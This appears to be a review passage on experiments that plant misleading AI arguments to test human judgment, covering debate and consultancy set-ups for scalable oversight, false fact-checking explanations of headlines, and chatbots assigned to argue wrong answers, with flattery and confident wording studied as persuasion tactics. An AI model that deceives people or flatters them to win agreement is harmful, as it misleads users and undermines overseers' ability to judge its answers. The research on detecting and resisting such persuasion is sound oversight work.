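# Deliberately misleading AI arguments as tests of human judgment

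## What a planted deception tests, and why honest trials are not enough

A planted deception is a misleading label, explanation or argument that an experimenter deliberately puts into a test. A judge, either a person or an AI model, has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have attached false verdicts to news headlines, had chatbots argue for the wrong answer to a physics puzzle, and had student debaters defend a misreading of a short story. They measure how often the judge believes the deception, and whether a safeguard such as a warning or an opposing argument makes this less common.

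These tests bring together two lines of research. Psychologists have long studied the judge-advisor system, in which one person receives advice and decides whether and how to use it. Computer scientists working on scalable oversight study how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Much of their worry is about training. Developers tune chatbots on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training produces models that only sound truthful.

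An experimenter who waits for an assistant that is right 95 times in 100 to make mistakes gets only five useful trials per hundred and can't choose which five. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose that employers also plant mistakes, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. They call a person over-reliant only if that person follows advice on a problem they would have solved better alone, so the planted mistake has to be one the person could have caught. A test also needs trials with good advice, because the paper warns that people who go through such drills may over-correct and start rejecting it.

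### Three judges and twenty questions

When an AI system is right, a person who judges well and a person who defers to it give the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that users who accept every answer from an accurate system will score well even though they are only complying. Trials in which the AI is wrong distinguish good judgment from deference.

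Three imaginary judges answer the same twenty questions, each with two possible answers. On ten of the questions the AI argues for the correct answer, and on the other ten the experimenter has it argue deceptively for the wrong one.

| Judge | AI argues for the correct answer | Planted deception | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the opposite | 0% | 100% | 50% |
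| Weighs the arguments | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An experimenter who ran only the ten honest questions would rank the follower first, ahead of the judge who weighs the arguments, and one who ran only the ten planted questions would rank the contrarian first. Showing that neither the follower nor the contrarian has any judgment requires both the planted trials and the honest control, which is the matching set of trials in which the AI argues for the correct answer. A warning that leads people to distrust all AI advice pushes real people towards the contrarian's row of the table, and anyone who counted only the planted trials would mistake that for success.

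The example has a published parallel. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider an AI that is right 70% of the time. Someone who always follows it scores 70%, and someone who always overrides it scores 30%. They then derive a general formula for a person who cannot tell good advice from bad. If *a* is the share of advice that is correct and *f* is how often the person follows it, expected accuracy is

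*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 70%, a person who blindly follows 70% of the advice can expect to score 58%, and could gain 12 points by following all of it, without having learned anything. If *a* is 50%, the expected score is 50% whatever *f* is. This is the argument for planting deceptions in exactly half the trials, because no general policy of trust or distrust can then beat chance. A score reliably above 50% has to come from weighing the arguments or already knowing the answer, and a good test also has to distinguish between these.

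The two kinds of trial still need separate scores. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable, with AI advice that was correct on 75% of the listings. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw what it concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Those who saw the extra verdicts accepted correct advice more often (74.7% versus 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%). Their overall accuracy was about 2.2 percentage points higher, a difference just short of statistical significance. They were more willing to agree with the AI, which improves accuracy when three quarters of its advice is correct. If half the advice had been wrong, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

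### The parts of a test

The experimenter needs questions whose correct answers are known but can be hidden from the judge. The questions must also be too hard for the judge to answer alone, because otherwise the judge doesn't need the argument. One way to ensure this is to choose puzzles on which people do badly. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 two-choice questions, half of them on physics, and 90 students who tried them without help got 47% right. Another way is to withhold information. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer, so the judges had almost no prior knowledge.

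The answer key can be wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations for headlines and trivia. One of their printed examples is the statement that an aeroplane's black box is black. The key marks it as true, and the "deceptive" explanation says the box is orange. Flight recorders are orange. If participants saw the item in that form, the explanation counted as honest misled them.

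Misleading arguments can come from people or from AI models. Michael and colleagues used people, mostly members of New York University's debate team. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to argue for an assigned answer. The used-car study planted no arguments. GPT-5.1 assessed a large number of listings, and the researchers then picked some that it had got wrong. Resisting a clumsy argument shows very little about a judge, so some experimenters apply optimisation pressure, which means selecting or training arguments for how well they persuade judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) drew up to 16 candidate arguments from a model and had a second model choose the most persuasive.

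The argument reaches the judge through a **channel**, which may be a bare label ("this is false"), a written explanation, a conversation or a debate. A channel that allows a longer argument gives the judge more to check and the arguer more chances to persuade.

Khan and colleagues used both people and language models as judges. Judges are told different things about the set-up in different studies, which probably affects how suspicious they are. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might not always be correct, but not that it was an AI or had an assigned side. Danry and colleagues disclosed the deceptive feedback only at the end.

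If the test includes a safeguard, that safeguard is ideally the only difference between two groups. Jones and colleagues, for example, ran one experiment in which participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, then repeated the procedure without that feedback.

Belief shift is the difference between a person's judgment before and after seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether the AI convinced someone or the person agreed with it all along. They therefore ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again, and they score only the cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer. They count how many people who started out wrong accepted the correction, and how many who started out right held firm against bad advice. Many studies record finer changes.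 Danry and colleagues used a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and Michael and colleagues asked for new probabilities in every round.

The method has drawbacks. People who have committed to an answer may cling to it, and, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, many real decisions involve no independent first answer. People who are unsure may also switch answers by chance. Jones and colleagues allow for this with a baseline of (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the person's starting confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. The expected rate of chance switching therefore falls from one half at no confidence to zero at certainty. An advisor gets credit for persuasion only when people switch more often than this baseline.

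### Deception, error and persuasion

In most of these studies, "deceptive" describes the text rather than the model's intentions. Danry and colleagues call an explanation deceptive if it defends the wrong label and honest if it defends the right one.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes the standard philosophical view that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief in someone else. A speaker can say false things by mistake or while playing a role without lying. By that standard, a model that argues for an assigned wrong answer looks more like an actor than a liar, and the experimenter is the one who intends to mislead.

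Researchers who study deception by AI systems disagree about how to define it. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires that the model deliberately try to create a belief that it considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) does not require intent, on the ground that nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also leaves out intent, but requires that the false belief serve the system's objectives. A planted deception need not meet even that condition, because the model gains nothing obvious if the judge believes it. Tests that use planted deceptions therefore provide evidence about how judges cope with misleading arguments, but hardly any about whether AI systems are inclined to produce them.

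Honest error and deliberate deception can produce the same false statement. A model may repeat a popular misconception because its training made those words likely, or it may favour a false statement because it misleads. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) treats these as different causes that need different evidence. People seem to be poor at telling the two apart. Jones and colleagues asked people who had dealt with a consistently wrong advisor whether it had made errors or had followed instructions to mislead. The average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.7 for error and 5.9 for instructed deception, so participants had noticed that the advisor was unreliable but could not tell why.

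Persuasion is a broader category than deception because it includes sound arguments for true claims, which should persuade. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review, divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and places deception under manipulation. Khan and colleagues accordingly measure persuasiveness by how often judges choose an arguer's answer, which requires no answer key. With a key, the honest control has a second use, which is to measure the truth advantage, or how much more often the same arguer wins with the correct answer than with the wrong one. If a model convinces judges of 60% of its false claims, a 90% win rate with true claims would mean that the judges are responding to something real in the arguments, whereas a 60% rate would mean that they are responding only to the arguer.

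### Consultancy and debate

In a consultancy, a single advisor argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions and hears from no opposing advisor. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the set-up as a baseline for debate, gave the consultant a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues ran every question both ways, so the consultant defended the wrong answer in exactly half the trials. *Confirmation bias* (2025) examines a variant called open consultancy, in which the advisor chooses which answer to defend, so the share of wrong advice depends on how often the advisor chooses the wrong answer.

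In a debate, two advisors argue for opposite answers before the same judge. One must defend the wrong answer, and each can attack the other's claims. The method relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Every debate also includes an honest control, because the judge always hears a case for the right answer, whereas a consultancy needs separate honest trials. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. A judge who always trusted or always distrusted the consultant would have been right 50% of the time.

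*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that everyday chatbot use has the structure of a consultancy, in which one model gives an answer and one person decides whether to accept it. The share of correct answers may differ, however. Michael and colleagues describe their consultancy as a worst case and note that a model trained on human ratings may be right more than half the time. Following the advice by default is a better policy for users of such a model than for a judge in the experiment, and the wrong answers those users receive are mixed in with many good ones.

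## False explanations attached to news headlines

Danry and colleagues, most of them at the MIT Media Lab, showed people news headlines, had an AI system call each one true or false, sometimes deceptively, with or without a reason, and measured how far people's ratings moved. The title of their first study, from 2022, calls deceptive AI systems "just as convincing" as honest ones. The title of a larger study, from 2024, calls them more convincing. The larger study gives good evidence that false explanations do harm, but the evidence that deceptive systems are more convincing than honest ones is much weaker.

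### The 2022 study

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), 128 people each rated 14 headlines on a scale from definitely false to definitely true. After rating a headline, they read an explanation of why it was true or false, then rated the headline again. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had written one honest and one deceptive explanation for each headline. Some participants believed the explanations came from a human fact-checker, and others believed they came from an AI fact-checking system. None of the participants knew that some explanations were deceptive.

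The researchers turned the ratings into an accuracy score, which gives more credit for a confident correct rating than for a hesitant one.

| Headlines | Before any explanation | After an honest one | After a deceptive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |
| False | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |

Averaged over the two kinds of headline, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about 24. These similar effects fit the title, but the researchers tested only whether each change differed from zero, not whether the two differed from each other. Attributing the explanations to an AI rather than a human made no detectable difference to accuracy, so it did not seem to make people noticeably more wary. Accuracy was 57.6% with the "AI" explanations and 56.1% with the "human" ones (*p* = 0.43, where *p* is the probability of a difference at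 least this large if there were no real effect).

### How the researchers made the explanations

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, CHI 2025) reports the larger experiment. The researchers started with 40 headlines and had GPT-3 write five honest and five deceptive explanations for each. They gave it 12 sample explanations to imitate, drawn at random from a public collection of 12,836 short claims, each with the reasons journalists at the fact-checking site PolitiFact gave for their verdict. The researchers then ranked GPT-3's explanations by how close they were in meaning to the headline and how little they repeated words, and kept the highest-ranked.

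After instruction from a professional fact-checker, each researcher then independently checked whether the surviving explanations were factually true and **logically valid**. An explanation was valid if the label would have to be correct were the explanation true. To judge validity, the researchers broke each text into premises, inferences and conclusions. They discussed their disagreements, dropped explanations whose truth did not match that of the headline, and removed others at random until valid and invalid ones were roughly balanced. This left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. The two types did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

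The 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues includes the complete list of headlines and explanations. Seventeen headlines are true and eleven are false, and half of the explanations in each group are invalid. The list gives the right answer for the flight-recorder item, so that error may appear only in the preprint's figure.

The researchers say that they wanted to see what deceptive explanations do "even when at their best". But they filtered for relevance and lack of repetition and never selected the explanations that people found most convincing, so the explanations were only lightly optimised to deceive. The honest explanations are no better. For the true headline that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland, the honest explanation says only that he was in Poland in March. Another wrongly calls Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary-general, the deputy secretary-general.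 Any difference between the effects of honest and deceptive explanations may therefore partly reflect how well GPT-3, which was several generations old by the time the final paper appeared, happened to write each of them.

### One experiment with two sets of numbers

The final paper covers 589 US citizens fluent in English. Each rated 20 headlines on a slider from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), received feedback from the AI, and could then revise the rating. The slider started at the person's previous answer, so leaving it there counted as no change. Participants were randomly assigned to see either labels alone (289 people) or labels with explanations (300 people). Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

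The preprint reports 23,840 ratings from 1,192 people, while the abstract of the final paper reports 11,780 ratings from 589 people. The preprint's totals include a second group, who rated trivia statements instead of headlines. The headline results are identical in both versions, so counting them as two experiments would count the same people twice. Some of the reported counts are inconsistent. The final paper's methods section still gives 23,840 observations for its 589 people, and the participants in the tables add up to 1,199, seven more than the preprint reports as having passed the attention check.

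### The label did most of the work

The comparison between bare labels and explanations belongs to the analysis that the researchers preregistered, meaning that they put their plan on public record in advance. They fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each feature of the feedback changes the average rating. Adding up its coefficients gives these averages:

| Feedback from the AI | False headlines | True headlines |
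|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| False label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| False label with deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

In Danry and colleagues' study, a false label without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 (*p* < 0.0001) and lowered belief in true ones by about one point, from 3.62 to 2.61. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 (*p* = 0.009) and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.40. Danry and colleagues report the changes for true headlines as −1.72 (*p* < 0.0001) and −0.72 (*p* = 0.0001), but these are interaction terms, which give the difference between the effect on true headlines and the effect on false ones. Adding the effects on false headlines gives the total effects on true ones, 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01 for the label and 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.40 for the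 explanation.

Adding explanations to the labels widened the gap between honest and deceptive feedback from 0.71 to 1.03 points on false headlines and from 1.01 to 1.41 on true ones. The label alone accounts for about 70% of the total effect in both cases. Participants who got a reason with the false label ended up, on average, a quarter of a point further from the truth than those who got only the label.

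This is the firmest result of the experiment, because the false label and the deceptive explanation moved ratings in the same direction on the same headlines, and participants were randomly assigned to see one or the other. But the effect was modest on a five-point scale, and it did not extend to trivia. A false label alone moved ratings of trivia by 1.19 points on false statements and 1.38 on true ones, more than it did with headlines, and the deceptive explanation had no significant additional effect (*p* = 0.94 and 0.19). Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so need no reason to change their minds. This is a guess, and the trivia comparison was not part of the preregistered plan.

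The averages also suggest that deceptive explanations reduced belief in true headlines more than they increased belief in false ones. False headlines still had an average rating of 2.64 after a deceptive explanation, below the midpoint of 3, so people leaned towards disbelieving them. The average for true headlines was also below the midpoint. Unintentional errors in AI fact-checking may follow the same pattern. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues in which ChatGPT 3.5 checked 40 political headlines without any instruction to mislead. It correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but labelled 20% of the true ones false and another 65% uncertain.

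### Explanations that do not support their label

The researchers classified every explanation as logically valid or invalid to test whether people noticed the difference. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (−0.35, *p* = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.13). Danry and colleagues conclude that training in logic could protect people, and suggest interfaces that ask users questions instead of giving them verdicts.

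An explanation can count as valid in this study simply by inventing direct confirmation of the headline. For the false headline that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, the explanation stated as fact that he had offered to buy the company, and the researchers classified it as valid. The explanation for the false headline that Anthony Fauci had won the Nobel Peace Prize cited an honour for his medical research. It is invalid because being honoured for research does not imply winning a Nobel Prize. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a plain-language summary of the study, describes invalid explanations as ones unrelated to the headline. The finding may therefore be that people discount irrelevant reasons, which is a more limited skill than logic and would not protect them against an outright fabrication.

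The evidence is also thin. Only eleven headlines were false, four with valid deceptive explanations and seven with invalid ones. Each headline had a single deceptive explanation, so a difference between the valid and invalid groups could just as well be due to the headlines themselves. The seven headlines with invalid explanations include reports that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay and that Michelle Obama had filed for divorce, and perhaps no explanation would convince people of those.

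According to the text, the analysis used only ratings from people who saw explanations, which would be about 6,000. But the table lists 11,780 ratings from all 589 people, almost half of whom never saw an explanation and so could not have reacted to its logic. If the analysis included everyone, the estimate of −0.35 is hard to interpret.

Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that average belief in false headlines was 2.58 with valid deceptive explanations, 2.35 with invalid deceptive ones, and 1.78 with invalid honest ones. A false label therefore raised belief by more than half a point compared with an honest one, even when the reason given was irrelevant. A false label with no explanation had a slightly larger effect, so an irrelevant reason may add nothing to the label's effect, but it does not cancel it.

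A second analysis in the preprint points in the same direction. After the experiment, the researchers had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, estimate how strongly the public would think each claim in an explanation supported the label. Deceptive explanations that GPT-4 scored as more supportive shifted people's judgments more, both on false headlines (*p* < 0.001) and on true ones (*p* < 0.01). Its estimates of how believable the public would find the claims themselves made no significant difference. The support scores are finer than a yes-or-no verdict on validity, but they are a model's estimates of readers' views, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data.

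### Who was harder to fool

One trait that Danry and colleagues thought might protect people was **cognitive reflection**, the habit of checking an answer that comes easily to mind, which earlier research had linked to spotting fake news. They measured it with three short puzzles. People who did well on the puzzles were not significantly harder to mislead, either with labels alone (*p* = 0.20 for both kinds of headline) or with explanations (*p* = 0.15 for both). Danry and colleagues call this result exploratory. Three questions measure the trait only roughly, so the study could have missed a moderate protective effect.

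People who reported more trust in the AI were more influenced by false labels, on both true and false headlines (*p* = 0.0001 for each). Adding explanations did not significantly strengthen this relationship (*p* = 0.79 and 0.59). But participants answered the trust questions after the task, and changing several answers on the AI's advice may have led them to report more trust in it. It is therefore unclear whether trust increased the labels' influence or resulted from it.

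Danry and colleagues found that higher self-rated knowledge was associated with more accurate ratings when the label was honest, but made no significant difference when the label was false. When a deceptive explanation defended a false headline, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable tended to believe the headline more (0.18, *p* = 0.02). The researchers suggest overconfidence as a possible cause, and add that people who consider themselves knowledgeable might be even more susceptible than others.

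The 0.18 is again an interaction term. Adding the other knowledge terms in the same table gives a total relation of −0.05, close to zero, between self-rated knowledge and belief in a false headline after a deceptive explanation. People who called themselves knowledgeable did not believe these headlines more than other people did, but the deceptive explanation removed the advantage they had after honest feedback. Participants also rated their knowledge after giving their beliefs and, according to the paper's description of the procedure, after the AI's feedback, so a convincing explanation could have made them feel better informed.

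Eight tests measured whether validity, reflection, trust and knowledge strengthen or weaken a deceptive explanation, with each factor tested once on true headlines and once on false ones. Two of the tests gave *p* = 0.02. A standard correction for running eight tests would require *p* below about 0.006, so both findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment before anyone bases a training programme on them.

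### Are deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

The 2025 title says that people change their beliefs "more often", but this claim rests on a different measure, how far their ratings moved. For each headline, Danry and colleagues took the absolute difference between the first and second ratings, then compared honest with deceptive explanations. Deceptive ones moved ratings further, by 0.40 points on true headlines (*p* < 0.0001) and 0.29 on false ones (*p* = 0.003).

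The paper notes that this comparison was not preregistered. It also seems to have become important late. An earlier abstract of the same experiment, in Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues' public release of the data and code (*mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*), compares deceptive explanations with bare labels and does not claim that deceptive explanations beat honest ones.

The measure is flawed because ratings can move further in one direction than the other. Suppose a reader gives a false headline a 2, "probably false". An honest explanation can lower the rating by one point at most, because the scale ends at 1, while a deceptive explanation can raise it by three. If the reader gives both explanations the same weight, and moves a third of the way towards the end of the scale that each argues for, the honest one shifts the rating by 0.33 and the deceptive one by a full point. The deceptive explanation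 then looks three times as persuasive.

The same thing happens with a true headline whenever the reader starts above 3. People whose first impressions are roughly right will generally appear more persuadable by deceptive advice than by honest advice, because honest advice mostly repeats what they already think. Schemmer and colleagues avoid part of this problem by scoring only the cases in which the advice contradicts the first answer. Another remedy is to include the first rating in the regression, but the regression that supports the claim in the paper's title has only one predictor, whether the explanation was deceptive.

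The published tables do not give the first ratings, but the averages follow from figures that they do give. After honest explanations, false headlines had an average rating of 1.61, and ratings had moved by 0.39, so they must have started at about 2.0. The figures for deceptive explanations, 2.64 and 0.68, lead back to almost the same place. True headlines started at about 3.25. These starting points show how much of the available room each kind of explanation used:

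| Headlines | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.39 of 1.0 points (39%) | 0.68 of 3.0 points (23%) |
| True | 0.54 of 1.75 points (31%) | 0.94 of 2.25 points (42%) |
| All, weighted by number of ratings | 0.48 of 1.46 points (33%) | 0.84 of 2.54 points (33%) |

Overall, both kinds of explanation moved people a third of the way. The advantage of deception disappears once the room to move is taken into account. (The calculation assumes that half of the explanations for each kind of headline were deceptive, as they were in the experiment as a whole.)

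Relative to how far ratings could still move, honest explanations had more effect than deceptive ones on false headlines, but less on true headlines. Limited room to move could therefore explain the whole result for false headlines, but probably not for true ones. Weak honest explanations, such as the one about Poland, may be part of the reason. The averages also hide differences between participants. Someone who had already rated a true headline 5 could not raise that rating, however good the honest explanation was.

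The 2022 study shows the opposite pattern. On false headlines, deceptive explanations used 59% of the available room, compared with 45% for honest ones. On true headlines, deceptive explanations used 21%, compared with 66% for honest ones. Since the two experiments produced their explanations in nearly the same way, the disagreement suggests that the outcome depends heavily on which headlines and explanations were included, which is unsurprising with 14 headlines in one study and 28 in the other.

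Danry and colleagues also suggest that deception might be more persuasive because false stories tend to be more novel and emotional. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) provides some independent support for the point about novelty. Participants talked with an AI that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory. Those who heard the case in favour reported getting more new information (6.15 versus 5.14 on a ten-point scale) and rated the arguments as stronger (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5). Because participants were rating the arguments themselves, the room-to-move problem does not apply in the same way. However, they had chosen theories they already found partly credible, and it is easier for an AI to persuade people when it agrees with them than when it contradicts them.

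The ratings are public, so anyone could investigate the question about headlines further without a new experiment. They could add the first rating to the regression, or compare honest and deceptive explanations only where people started near 3 and had equal room to move in both directions. Until someone does, the better reading of the evidence is, as in 2022, that the two kinds of explanation are "about equally convincing".

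### Tests with newer models

No one seems to have published a replication of the headline experiment with a newer model. In the closest recent test, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly identified as right or wrong.

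The wrong answers were the model's own mistakes, but the researchers chose how many each person would see. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a second DeepSeek model's explanation of why each answer was supposedly correct. The published rates imply that people who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and about 58% for people who also saw explanations.

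The explanations made people more willing to accept any answer, as Palod and colleagues emphasise, but they raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, the reverse of the claim in the 2025 title. With 25 people in each group, and so only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, a rise of five points could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differ greatly. A patient reader could in principle check the calculations in a false explanation of a physics problem, but a false explanation of a headline can cite an event that the reader cannot check on the spot.

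## AI advisors assigned the wrong answer in conversation

In a conversation, unlike with a written explanation, people can object to what an advisor says, and the advisor can answer the objection, try another argument or remind them that its last piece of advice was good. Their questions may expose a false claim, but a fluent reply may persuade them to accept it anyway. Three research groups have tested this in consultancies with a language model as the advisor.

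### A quiz with paid persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz of ten two-choice questions that rewarded correct answers. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone and the rest chatted about each question with an advisor, which was another participant for 354 of them and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the other 354. For each question, the advisor was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Human advisors earned money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew only that the advisor might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

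Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82.4% when it argued for correct answers and lowered it to 55.1% when it argued for wrong ones. The paid human advisors had smaller effects, raising accuracy to 78.0% and lowering it to 62.4%. Quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer about 3 percentage points more often than a human advisor's when that answer was correct, and 10 points more often when it was wrong.

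About a third of the questions were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher on a given day, so their answers weren't known during the conversation. Claude was given recent trend data and told to treat the more likely outcome as correct, so some of its "truthful" arguments must have supported answers that turned out to be wrong. That probably explains why people adopted the assigned answer in 88.6% of Claude's truthful trials but were right in only 82.4%.

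The human advisors are a modest benchmark. They could earn a bonus, but they were ordinary participants and wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Claude also used more expressions of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", but this wording accounts for less than a fifth of its advantage in the researchers' statistical model.

A follow-up study used the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. It had no human advisors, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study on the types of question that both studies used. DeepSeek was not significantly better than the humans at arguing for correct answers, but it misled people more often (34.7% versus 28.2%, *p* = 0.013). It used expressions of certainty even more than Claude did but was less persuasive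 overall, which also suggests that confident wording explains only a small part of the models' persuasiveness. Across all the follow-up questions, DeepSeek's deceptive arguments lowered accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

Both models became less persuasive as the quiz went on, while the human advisors did not. The decline was concentrated in the deceptive trials, where Claude's persuasiveness fell by about 1.6 points per question. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude less often (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6%). A similar comparison for human advisors showed no drop, which is some evidence that this drop wasn't just because people who hold out once are harder to persuade. Many of the questions were also easy enough that quiz takers could tell without help that the advisor was wrong, as when someone who knows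 that Orwell wrote *1984* hears an argument for "Orchard".

### Five conversations with one advisor

In their four experiments, Jones and colleagues varied the advisor's record. In each one, people answered 30 quiz questions alone and then had five exchanges with one advisor about questions from that set. The advisor argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four exchanges. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's own answer. The table shows how many people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth exchange. A "hint" is a single message that names a supposedly correct answer and gives no reason.

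| Experiment and advisor | Average starting confidence | Feedback after each answer | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 (123 students) | 21% | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 (128 students) | 23% | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 (106 students) | 95% | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 (97 students) | 95% | No | 38% | – | 48% |
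| 3: Hint, with feedback | 95% | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: Hint, without feedback | 95% | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 (140 adults) | 90% | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human (123 adults) | 90% | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When students got no feedback in the second experiment, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had been right four times. But those students were close to guessing. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of students in the first experiment, where the final questions were chosen the same way, would have switched answers by chance.

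The third experiment was a harder test because its final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The advisor therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and only about 3% of students would have switched by chance. Among students who received no feedback, 48% gave up their correct answer when the advisor had never been right before, and 38% did so when it had always been right, a difference that was not significant.

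Feedback cut the success of the advisor with a bad record in the fifth conversation from 48% to 21%. Seeing good advice confirmed seems to have made the later planted deception more effective, raising the success of the advisor with a good record from 38% to 67%. Jones and colleagues do not test this increase separately, but with 39 to 61 people in each group, a 29-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. They describe the results as people calibrating their trust, which is true of trust in the advisor, but everyone who followed either advisor in that conversation was misled.

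In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 already persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, which left little room for trust to grow. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that trust in AI advisors starts high and "is lost rather than gained". By one comparison, four correct pieces of advice raised GPT-5's success rate from 74% to 90% (*p* = 0.041), but by others the increase was not significant. People were harder to persuade in the third experiment, so a record of good advice had more room to help.

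Students without feedback did notice some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they initially disagreed with the advisor's answer, they came to accept it 81% of the time if it was true and only 48% of the time if it was false. But those who had resisted several false arguments were no more suspicious of the advisor in the fifth conversation. Feedback did not always stop students from following an advisor they distrusted. In the first experiment, students rated the consistently wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% took its advice on the final question.

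Some of the most striking results for false claims come from very small groups. In the first experiment, an advisor with a perfect record persuaded 96% of 24 people to accept a false answer in the fifth conversation, and an advisor with a mixed record persuaded 71% of 21 people. A 95% confidence interval for the 71% figure is about 50% to 86%. The third experiment gives firmer evidence because all 203 people who talked with its advisor heard a false argument at the end.

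#### Hints and human advisors

In the third experiment, conversations changed 42% of final answers and hints changed 17%, so the model's messages had more effect than its verdict alone. The hints also lacked reasons, so this comparison does not show how much the live exchange contributed. A third group reading a fixed written argument would have separated the effect of the exchange from that of the reasons. The effect of a good record was not significantly smaller for hints than for conversations, which suggests that people mainly learned how often the advisor was right rather than forming a relationship with it.

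The fourth experiment paired some people with another participant, who was told to persuade them of an assigned answer. GPT-5 succeeded in 83% of all its conversations and the human advisors in 65%. Of the people who talked with GPT-5, 94% realised it was an AI, so its success did not depend on passing as a person.

A good record helped GPT-5 but not the human advisors. Jones and colleagues suggest that the humans hurt their own credibility by explaining correct answers badly. When the humans argued for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One told a partner that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". A partner who later learned that the answer was right might still have had little reason to trust that advisor.

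#### Flattery and the willingness to think

Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with success. When it appeared in the advisor's opening message, the odds of persuading the person were about 2.5 times as high, after controlling for several features of the person's first message. However, the study did not assign flattery at random, and advisors may have praised people who already seemed to be changing their minds. GPT-5 was still very persuasive though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

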